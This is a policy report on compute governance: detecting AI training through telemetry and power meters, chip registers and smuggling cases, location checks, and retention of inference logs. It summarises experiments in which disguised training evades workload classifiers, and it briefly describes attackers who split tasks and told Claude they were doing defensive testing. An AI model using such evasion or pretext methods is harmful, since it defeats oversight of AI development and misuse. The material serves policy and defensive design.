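| Kimpson and colleagues | 5 minutes | At least 96% of training runs detected, with 1% false alarms |

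Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier on a chip model left out of its training data, and its accuracy barely dropped. That is encouraging for regulators, who would not need a new classifier for each new chip. Heim and colleagues had found the earlier evidence less convincing. They cited a classifier that was 95 percent accurate on a public dataset of more than 3,000 workloads, but noted that researchers had mostly created such workloads themselves, on few types of hardware. The same objection applies to the 2026 experiments, none of which used a commercial operator's real jobs.

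Even a small error rate produces many false alarms at a busy operator. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.1 percent of non-training runs. If an operator with Alibaba's 18,000 jobs a day applied it to all of them, and few were training, it would raise more than 500 false alarms a day. Restricting it to the largest 3.3 percent of jobs would reduce that to about 18. A power meter with a 1 percent false-alarm rate per five-minute period would raise about three false alarms a day at a facility with an honest operator. Kimpson and colleagues reduce this problem by combining a whole day's readings before deciding whether to raise an alarm.

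A match on the facility meter shows only a regular schedule, which other heavy computing, including some bulk inference, can also produce. It can't distinguish a prohibited training run from a permitted one, so the sensible response is to ask the customer about the workload. Heim and colleagues likewise propose that the operator investigate further when the classifier's result contradicts a customer's declaration or is uncertain.

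### Customers who disguise their work

All three teams also tested disguised training. Rahman and Tajdari ran five rounds in which they invented new disguises and then retrained the classifier. It detected every disguise it had been trained on, but it was right only 43 to 87 percent of the time on unfamiliar ones designed with knowledge of how an earlier version worked. Training spread over several chips was much harder to hide, with detection rates of at least 99.6 percent. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips.

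Gargiulo and Kulp's detector caught at least 99 percent of training under three of four disguises, even when the disguise was new to it. Under the fourth, it caught 48 to 88 percent, which rose to at least 98 percent after they added a rule for that disguise. On the simulated facility meter, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute periods, but over a full day the meter still caught 87 percent of these runs.

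Disguises also make training slower or less efficient. The disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, and a 69 percent reduction makes a job take more than three times as long. In tests on a very small model, Kimpson and colleagues found that the disguise most effective against their meter required 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that figure held at full scale, a run of 69 million chip-hours would grow to about 133 million.

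Fooling the classifier takes extra chip-hours, which appear on the customer's bill and make the customer stand out more in the compute accounts. An authority can therefore require every customer that uses more than a certain number of chip-hours to explain its usage, however the classifier labels its work. It would then need the classifier mainly to test those explanations.

This argument assumes that the operator is honest. Readings from the chip pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold against a dishonest operator only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering. An outside power meter avoids that problem but is a poor guide to how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* calculated from tests on A100 chips that, in the worst case, the power record could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the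 machine's capacity, so it set no limit. With the strictest additional conditions, including a chance to repeat the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 percent.

### How much telemetry to store

For a data center with 100,000 chips, suppose the operator records 50 measurements per chip every 10 seconds and stores each in 8 bytes. One round of readings takes up

100,000 × 50 × 8 bytes = 40 megabytes.

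A year has about 3.15 million such rounds, so the total is about 126 terabytes before compression. That is 3.5 percent of the space the start-up's hourly checkpoints would need for one month of training, so storage cost is a weak objection to keeping telemetry.

The interval between readings matters more than the total. Readings every 10 seconds can't reveal a rhythm that repeats every second, and Kimpson and colleagues' method requires at least two readings a second. At that rate and 8 bytes a reading, one meter for the whole facility would produce about half a gigabyte a year. Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals, recorded every second for 100,000 chips, would take up 227 terabytes a year. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe would produce 80 megabytes a second for each chip, so it is practical only for short spot checks.

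An operator could keep the detailed readings for 90 days and only hourly averages after that. For the 50 measurements, the detailed readings would take up 31 terabytes, and each further year of averages would add about a third of a terabyte. The averages would still support compute accounting but would not show the training rhythm. The operator would therefore have to classify large jobs before deleting the detailed readings, and an investigator three years later would have only the old classifier's result. Keeping the detailed readings for the few largest jobs would solve most of this problem at little cost.

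Privacy is a better reason to limit retention. Rahman and Tajdari describe their readings as privacy-preserving because they contain no code, training data or model weights. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals to work out the design and even the weights of AI models. Those attacks generally need more than one reading a second, which suggests that recordings with the highest sampling rates should be kept for the shortest time.

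### What a computing threshold misses

Many AI rules apply only above a certain number of operations. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main ones. The same assumptions as before, 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent utilization, convert them into machine time:

| Operations | Chip-hours | Time on 30,000 chips | Where the threshold appears |
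|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 69,000 | 2.3 hours | President Biden's revoked AI order, for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| 10^24 | 690,000 | 23 hours | A 2025 proposal for an international ban on larger runs |
| 10^25 | 6.9 million | 9.6 days | EU AI Act |
| 10^26 | 69 million | 96 days | California's SB 53; President Biden's order, for other models |

Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the highest of these thresholds misses some of the most capable models. In December 2026, the company's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, according to *backslashN's Shortform*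 (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that cites a clarification from the company. A reply to the post points out that Anthropic's largest models could have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as warning that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 training FLOPs alone could miss capable models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for large developers, even though it believes the change would affect it more than most because it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

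The start-up's rental of 7.2 million chip-hours would fall just above that lower threshold, so more customers would need ownership files. The lower threshold may also become outdated soon, because McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. A licensing law should therefore let the authority change the threshold without new legislation.

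Reinforcement learning also blurs the line between training and inference, which workload classification depends on. The model first generates many attempts, which is inference and looks like it on a meter, and then trains on the results. A classifier that searched only for training would miss the first part, as with job C in the example above. Yet Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code, abilities that regulators care about. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns more generally that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules. Dean and Larsen's field for inference that feeds into training would help identify such jobs. An operator could partly check what is entered there by looking at the traffic between the machines that generate the attempts and those that learn from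 them.

An operator's records may also omit work done elsewhere. If a customer starts from a model someone else published, the operator sees only the additional training. A company may split one run across several of its own sites for legitimate reasons, such as limited electricity at each. If all the sites are licensed, a shared identifier for the run would let an authority add up the parts.

Rahman modeled a harder case, in which a developer spreads training over many sites that are each too small for regulators to monitor. In the model, this was feasible even for very large runs, though less efficient than using one data center and much more expensive at the largest scales. Rahman extrapolated these results from smaller published experiments. Sites this small would probably fall below any licensing threshold, so they would have no mandatory job records to compare. Rahman recommends tracking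 chips, examining companies' accounts, encouraging whistleblowers, and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

For licensed facilities, these gaps matter less if the operator records every job, including those below the threshold. Each basic entry could list the account, times, chips and links to related jobs, and even millions of entries would take up very little space. The operator would use the threshold only to determine which customers need a full ownership file and which runs it must report. If a model trained with 10^25 operations later turned out to be dangerous, investigators would have its job records even if the threshold at the time had been 10^26.

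## Counting the chips: inventory, transfer and disposal records

A job record lists the machines a workload used, so it is only as complete as the operator's list of machines. An operator that left 5,000 accelerators off that list could train a model on them without leaving a gap in its job records. A chip register is meant to prevent this by extending the ordinary chip inventory to track every accelerator from delivery until the operator sells or destroys it. The register contains no information about customers or their work, so it is probably the least intrusive record a license could require.

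The chip count also limits what an operator can plausibly claim. Under the last section's assumptions, 30,000 accelerators need about 96 days to complete 10^26 operations. An authority that trusts the count can calculate this without inspecting any jobs.

| Entry | What it records | Outside record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Serial number and model | The number on the label and the one stored in the chip | Manufacturer's sales records |
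| Cryptographic identity | A public key matching a secret key inside the chip, with which the chip can sign messages | Manufacturer's list of keys |
| Location | Building, hall, rack and node | None, short of a visit or remote check |
| Owner | Legal owner, and any lender with a claim on the chip | Purchase contract, lender's files |
| Repair | Dates out and in, fault, replacement chip | Repair firm's log |
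| Transfer | Buyer, carrier, destination | Buyer's receipt, customs records |
| Destruction | Date, method, witness | Recycler's certificate |

If each chip generated 20 entries of a kilobyte each over its life, a register of 100,000 chips would take up 2 gigabytes.

### One accelerator from delivery to disposal

One of the eight accelerators in the node that failed during the start-up's training job reached the data center in January 2027 inside a sealed server. Warehouse staff scanned the label on the crate. Unless someone checks the chips themselves, the first inventory entry only repeats the supplier's packing list. The operator can read each chip's stored identity when the server first starts, but the server may sit in storage for months before that, waiting for power or cooling.

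In March the node fails, and the chip goes to a repair firm. Repair firms often send back a different unit, so the register has to link the old chip to its replacement. Otherwise the old one stays listed as "in repair" indefinitely. If 5 percent of 100,000 accelerators failed each year, 5,000 would be listed as "in repair" at some point, and a few hundred missing chips would be hard to notice among them. It would help to limit how long a chip can be listed this way before the operator has to say where it is.

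Suppose this chip comes back and the operator sells it to a broker in 2031. A gap in the record is most likely at this point, because the buyer may have no license and keep no register. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that companies notify BIS of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. If buyer and seller both had to report, BIS could spot a sale that the seller reported but the buyer did not.

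The last owner sends the chip to a recycler in 2034 and receives a certificate of destruction. A recycler may earn more by selling a working chip than by shredding it, so the certificate is weak evidence that the chip was destroyed unless it lists serial numbers and an independent witness watched the shredding.

The retention period should start when the chip leaves the register. If the operator only had to keep each entry for five years after making it, it could delete the delivery record in January 2032, two years before the chip's supposed destruction.

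### What smuggling cases show about paper inventories

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that false documents listed the company as the end user. It also alleges that at least $510 million worth of the servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) connects the case to the server maker Supermicro.

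The manufacturer's compliance staff audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, but prosecutors say the conspirators had put non-working replicas in a rented warehouse. They allegedly labeled some of the same replicas with serial numbers before a Commerce Department inspection. The U.S. Department of Justice describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it worked. The defendants are presumed innocent.

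A Texas case is firmer evidence because it led to guilty pleas. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a businessman and his company had admitted to smuggling as part of a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The shipping papers misdescribed the goods. According to prosecutors, others in the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company.

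In both cases the suspects produced the documents and controlled the labels, so an auditor who compared the two would have found that they agreed. Officials seem to distrust shipping papers too, since they hid location trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Visits are an old remedy, and *Export Controls* (2004), from Congress's audit agency, the GAO, describes how Commerce staff travel to foreign companies to verify the location and use of exported goods.

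Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that chips with the computing power of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s were smuggled to China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Kondi's *Covert Compute* (2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace likely smuggling routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

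These cases can't show how often paper inventories fail, because prosecutors have little reason to investigate the ones that are accurate. They also concern buyers who allegedly meant to deceive from the start. The operator of a licensed data center has a known address and a large investment to lose. It would have less reason to sell chips secretly, but possibly more reason to hide chips it was using.

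### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector can't examine 100,000 accelerators in a visit, but a random sample goes a long way. Suppose a share *f* of the chips on the register is missing. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is present is 1 − *f*, and the chance that *n* independent choices are all present is (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore

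1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If 1 percent of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 300 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The total number of chips hardly matters, as with spot checks on a model's answers. As a rule of thumb, 95 percent confidence takes about 3/*f* checks, where *f* is the fraction missing. If only 0.1 percent are missing, 300 checks would find a missing chip just 26 percent of the time, and the inspector would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95 percent.

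Shavit assumed that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year in training inspections. At that rate, 300 checks would take one person nearly four months. Those inspections included reading stored data and looking for tampering, so confirming only the chips' identities should be much faster.

The formula's most fragile assumption is that the inspector always recognizes a missing chip. If the inspector detects a substitute only with probability *d*, the chance of success falls to 1 − (1 − *fd*)^*n*. With 1 percent missing and 300 checks, the chance is 78 percent when *d* is one half and 26 percent when *d* is one tenth. If the inspector never detects a substitute, the chance is zero regardless of the number of checks.

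In the March 2026 case, the $510 million of diverted servers was about a fifth of what the company bought. If a fifth of the servers were missing and replicas stood in their place, an inspector who could reliably recognize a replica would have needed to check only 14 machines at random for a 95 percent chance of finding a replica. Checking more machines would not have made up for an inability to recognize replicas. That would have required a better test, such as starting each selected machine and having its chips identify themselves.

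The choices must also be independent. Chips usually come eight to a server, so they tend to go missing eight at a time. An inspector who picks 38 servers and checks every chip in them covers about 300 chips but makes only 38 independent choices. If 1 percent of servers are missing, the chance of finding a gap is about 32 percent. Picking 300 chips in 300 different servers brings the chance back to 95 percent.

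Advance notice of a visit also undermines the calculation. An operator that knows the date can borrow chips from another site, so that *f* is zero when the inspector arrives. If it also knows which entries the inspector has chosen, it needs to produce only those 300. The inspector should draw the sample on arrival, and nobody should move hardware until the check is over. Inspecting several of the operator's sites on the same day would make borrowing harder. *Patel* may require that the operator be able to contest an inspection before it happens. That would also give the operator notice, so officers might have to guard the hardware until the hearing.

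Even an honest operator's records will contain errors. If 0.2 percent of entries are out of date, a sample of 300 has a 45 percent chance of including at least one. A single missing chip should lead to questions and a larger sample before any penalty.

None of this finds chips that the operator never registered, which may be the bigger worry when the operator trains its own models. To find those, the inspector has to choose machines in the hall and look them up in the register. The electricity meter also helps, because 5,000 unregistered accelerators, at a little over a kilowatt each, would draw more than 5 megawatts while they ran.

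### Checking locations remotely

Visits are expensive when chips are spread around the world, so researchers have looked for ways to check locations remotely. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the options. Feldgoise explained the findings to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview published that October. The interview's introduction cites an estimate that smugglers moved over 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but does not attribute it to CSET.

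The researchers judged five kinds of check by whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria. Mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory management software fell short on security, as did two other forms of geolocation, satellite positioning and estimates based on a chip's network connections. A register run only on the operator's own software would have the same security weakness as inventory management software.

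In ping-based verification, a trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply that takes *t* seconds comes from a chip at most

200,000 × *t* ÷ 2 kilometers

away along the cable. A reply within one millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometers. Network congestion can only add delay, so a fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, while a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away.

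The team simulated more than 10 million combinations of assumptions, and physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. It concluded that location checks would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price, but that policymakers had paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that the checks would need 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Investigating the leads would cost extra.

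Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure cited in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two neighboring data centers. The method also relies on a secret key inside each chip, which Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract. They propose identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead, and correctly re-identified up to 100 percent of chips in small-scale tests.

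A chip in a storeroom, a repair shop or a smuggler's crate doesn't respond to pings, so regulators need a register to know which chips shouldn't respond and where the others should be. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommended combining location checks with a central registry. CSET wants one body to know each chip's intended location even after several changes of owner, and would have an independent third party certified by BIS run the servers.

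### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some of this for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, under which the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits or inventories at the approved destination. Commerce would choose among these, so the law would not necessarily require a tracker in every chip.

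The Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to impose the requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. By the same deadline, it would have to issue a rule requiring companies to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip had stayed out of prohibited countries, or when there was evidence of tampering. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, in effect creating a national register of exports.

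The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November, MIT Technology Review reported a claim by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed that the company could meet the requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Foster had nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

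Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence than a supporter's memory of a private conversation. On November 30 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out accelerators to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying chips' identity and location. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the free tool already monitored more than 100,000 chips. The company gave no start date, and Voltgrid News relays a report that the tool relies on signed statements that work only on the two newest chip generations. So tracking looks feasible for new chips and doubtful for many of those already sold. The audit option needs no new technology, so "infeasible" is a poor description of the bill as a whole.

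*Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, raises a more lasting objection, which is that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The objection is correct, so a register can't replace customer files or job records.

The bill's supporters plan to pass it as part of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on December 3 to attach it and two other chip bills to the defense bill. As of December 5, the final text was pending and the measure was not law. Its requirements would apply to chips abroad, so a data center in Texas would have to meet only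 the requirements set by a licensing authority. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, and the chip would have to verify the license before it could connect.

### The register for radioactive sources

The United States already runs a register of this kind for the stronger radioactive sources used in medicine and industry. Since 2009, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's National Source Tracking System has tracked each source from manufacture or import to disposal or export. A license holder that makes, sends, receives, dismantles or disposes of a source must report the event by the end of the next business day, giving the source's maker, model and serial number. Sender and receiver both report, so a shipment that never arrives leaves an unmatched entry. Every January, license holders check the register against the sources they have.

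The most revealing evidence comes from undercover GAO tests that bypassed the register instead of falsifying it. In a test published in 2016, investigators set up fake companies and obtained a real license in one of three attempts. They then got two sellers to agree to supply sources that were each too weak for the register to cover but together would have reached its threshold. In 2022 GAO reported that its investigators had used forged licenses to buy sources below the threshold from two vendors. The tests do not measure how often registered sources go missing, so they are better evidence about what the register covers than about how accurate it is.

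Both weaknesses could recur with accelerators. If small purchases were exempt, a buyer could assemble a large cluster from many of them, so a register should cover every chip above a given speed. Sellers should also confirm a buyer's license with the authority that issued it instead of accepting a copy.

The harder problem is deciding who has to report. Anyone who lawfully buys a strong radioactive source in the United States needs a license, so the next holder is also regulated. If a chip register applied only to large data centers, an accelerator would disappear from the records once its operator sold it to a smaller firm. An inexpensive partial remedy would be to require the selling operator to report the buyer's name and the serial numbers, which would give investigators at least a starting point. Tracking the chip beyond that buyer would mean extending the duty to companies not otherwise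 covered by a data center license.

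## Whether to keep the content of inference requests or only usage data

Job records and chip registers don't show what people ask a finished model to do, and someone can use a model for fraud or hacking without causing unusual power readings. A license could fill this gap by requiring companies to keep the content of requests, or it could require only usage metadata, such as the account, time and volume of each request.

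### Who can see a request

A request travels to the model over an encrypted connection, so outsiders on the network can't read it. The firm that serves the model has to decrypt it, because in practice models need readable text. The firm can then store the text or discard it.

Whether the data center's operator can also read the requests depends on who runs the model. A lab that uses its own machines is the operator, so it can read them. When a lab rents machines, the operator can record the volume and network addresses of the encrypted traffic but normally can't read it, especially if the lab uses confidential computing. Some cloud companies also sell access to a lab's model through their own services, in which case the text may stay with the cloud company. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, text retained from customers who use its Claude models through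 Amazon Bedrock stays in Amazon's cloud. If a customer downloads a published model and runs it on rented machines, the lab that made the model never receives the requests.

In many cases, a compute operator has no readable text to keep. Ordering it to break its customers' encryption would raise the constitutional problems that Lu describes, so a rule to keep content would have to apply to the firm that serves the model. Even that firm may not know who typed a request. If a bank builds an assistant on a lab's model, the lab sees the bank's account, and only the bank can trace a request to one of its employees.

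### Five options

| What the firm keeps | What an investigator could learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| All content | What each user asked and what the model answered | Exposes everyone's text to leaks and court orders |
| Flagged content only | The text of requests that a safety classifier caught | Loses the harmless-looking parts of an attack |
| Safety scores without text | Which accounts set off alarms, when and how serious they were | Nobody can check whether an alarm was right |
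| Usage metadata only | Who used which model, when and how much | Rarely reveals the purpose |
| Nothing | Only what billing records show | Makes repeated abuse hard to connect |

Storage cost matters little in this choice. A service that handled a billion requests a day would accumulate 300 terabytes of text in 30 days at 10 kilobytes per request, or 6 terabytes of usage data at 200 bytes per request.

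Keeping only flagged content would greatly reduce the amount of text stored, but most of what remained would be harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Out of a billion requests a day, it would flag 9,000 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones.

Saving only the requests that a classifier flags would also preserve too little of an attack spread over many requests. If a hacker sends 200 requests and the classifier has an independent 1 percent chance of flagging each, the chance that it flags at least one is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. On average, though, the firm would save only two of the 200, leaving investigators with a lead but almost no context. A firm can avoid this by keeping all text for a few weeks and saving an account's recent history when the classifier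 flags one of its requests.

### What misuse investigations relied on

The labs' main argument for storing text is that some attacks look innocent when each request is viewed alone. An OpenAI representative quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* described requests that each resemble ordinary research but together suggest a cyberattack. Anthropic gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work.

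Two of Anthropic's published investigations depended heavily on the text of requests. In August 2025 the company described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and write ransom demands. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attempts to break into about 30 organizations. The group had divided the work into small tasks and told the model that it was doing defensive security testing. Claude was handling thousands of requests, often several a second, so metadata could have revealed an unusual account. But a software company running automated tests can produce similar traffic, so Anthropic needed the text to establish what the requests were for.

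Account patterns mattered more than content in a case that Anthropic published in February 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That averages about 667 exchanges per account, which many honest customers would exceed. Anthropic connected the accounts largely through network addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The text of the exchanges helped show which abilities the companies were trying to copy.

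Older cases show a similar split between abuse found through content and abuse found through usage data. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes an Anthropic tool that groups similar conversations. The tool found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic, although no single conversation broke the rules. Investigators needed the text to notice the similarity. In another case, the volume of traffic from several accounts suggested that their owners were reselling access to Claude.

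These cases are good evidence that text helps detect misuse, but poor evidence of how much would go undetected without it. The company had both text and metadata throughout and never tested how well it could detect misuse with metadata alone. It also chose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, but not how many of those bans required a person or program to read stored conversations.

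### What companies keep now

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models, including for business customers whose text it had previously discarded. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* listed six models under this rule, the newest being Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Automated systems examine the stored text, and approved staff may read it in limited circumstances, such as when it has been flagged. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, but approved business customers can choose zero data retention, under which OpenAI discards prompts and answers after processing them.

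| Service | Record | Period |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business access by default | Prompts, answers and classifier results | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | No text, except images flagged as possible child abuse | None for ordinary requests |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Prompts and answers | At least 30 days by default |
| Anthropic, chats flagged as violations | Prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |
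| Anthropic, the same flagged chats | Safety scores | Up to 7 years |

The first row comes from OpenAI's developer documentation, and the last two come from Anthropic's consumer policy, which has the same periods as its commercial one. If consumers let Anthropic train on their chats, the period extends to five years, as AiNews reported when the company introduced that choice.

Keeping the text for thirty days is long enough to notice many coordinated attacks but too short for an accident that comes to light years later. The scores are kept for seven years, but a score is difficult to challenge without the text it rated. An investigator in 2032 might learn that a classifier had rated a 2026 chat as dangerous but have no way to find out whether the user was planning a crime or writing a novel.

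The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring or credit scoring, to log events automatically. Providers and the organizations using these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The logs must help identify risks and monitor how the system operates, but the Act doesn't generally require a copy of every prompt and answer. For certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the log must include the input data that led to a match, which resembles the flagged-content option.

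These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company should check which date now applies to its system. The duties depend on how someone uses a model, so a data center does not become subject to them just by running large models.

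### The OpenAI preservation order

Requests can include medical questions, legal advice, computer code and business plans. If usage is steady, a company that keeps chats for five years could expose about 60 times as many in a breach as one that deletes them after 30 days.

A court can also override a company's deletion policy. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted it to preserve ChatGPT's answers as possible evidence. On May 13, 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison, a software developer, noted that the order included temporary chats. According to The Decoder, it applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to business customers using OpenAI's programming interface without a zero-retention agreement. The court refused to narrow the order days later, according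 to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*.

The two sides agreed to end the continuing duty to preserve data, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved the agreement on October 9 in its *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI (2025) gave September 26 as the date the duty ended. The company still had to store some data from April to September 2025, but no longer had to store conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, adds that it had to keep data from accounts the Times had flagged.

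The order lasted less than five months, but people who deleted a chat in that time could not be sure it was gone. Customers with zero retention were unaffected because OpenAI held no logs of their text. A licensing law that promised deletion after 30 days would therefore need to specify whether a private lawsuit could extend that period, and for which accounts.

The best evidence that retention discourages lawful use comes from businesses. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes how Anthropic's 30-day retention rule conflicted with the requirements of regulated companies. Anthropic announced an alternative within three months. These firms have lawyers and can negotiate, so their reaction is weak evidence of how many individuals would stop asking a chatbot about an illness.

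### Whether metadata is harmless

Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell studied a similar question for telephones in *Evaluating the privacy properties of telephone metadata* (2016), published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. According to Akpan's *The secret things you give away through your phone metadata* (2016), 823 volunteers installed an app that recorded the numbers, times and lengths of their calls and texts, but no names or conversations. The data covered 251,788 calls and more than 1.2 million texts.

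The researchers tried to identify the owners of 30,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. They identified 32 percent using Facebook, Yelp and Google Places, and reached 82 percent with a $19.95 public-records service and 70 minutes of web searches. They also looked for sensitive facts. One volunteer had received calls from a cardiology group and a drugstore and had called a hotline for a heart monitor. The researchers inferred that this person had an irregular heartbeat, and confirmed it.

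A short retention period would not have prevented this. Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016) reports that roughly six months of records were enough, at a time when the US government had just shortened its search window from five years to 18 months. According to the study's conclusion, quoted by Boing Boing (2016), the sample was small and unrepresentative, so the percentages are uncertain. But a few confirmed cases still disprove the claim that telephone metadata is never sensitive.

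The account, time and volume of a chatbot request reveal much less about its subject than a phone record reveals about a call. A phone record identifies the clinic that someone called, while every request to a chatbot goes to the same company. Network addresses can still show where a person works and travels, and an account with a specialized medical assistant suggests an illness. Very detailed timing is also risky. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that the size and timing of encrypted chatbot traffic can reveal a conversation's topic. A firm could record the total volume of each request without keeping the timing of every packet.

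Safety scores are also more sensitive than ordinary metadata because a classifier derives them from the text. A "self-harm" label on a named account reveals something about the content of that text that the account's login times would not.

### What European courts have allowed

European judges have treated metadata as sensitive for more than a decade. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive that made telecom companies retain traffic and location data about nearly everyone, even though the directive did not cover the content of communications. In 2022 the court rejected a German law that required much shorter retention, ten weeks for traffic data and four for location data, as SCL's *Court of Justice confirms EU law prevents general and indiscriminate retention* (2022) reports.

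The court has not banned all retention. Mildebrath and González Vidal (2026), in *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework*, explain that governments may require general retention to protect national security, subject to safeguards. To fight serious crime, they have to limit retention by objective criteria such as place, time or group of people. In April 2024 the court allowed general retention of network addresses to investigate ordinary offenses, provided the system prevented officials from drawing precise conclusions about people's private lives. Linking the addresses to traffic or location data, for example, could make the interference serious, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled on Data Retention of IP Addresses in Piracy Cases*.

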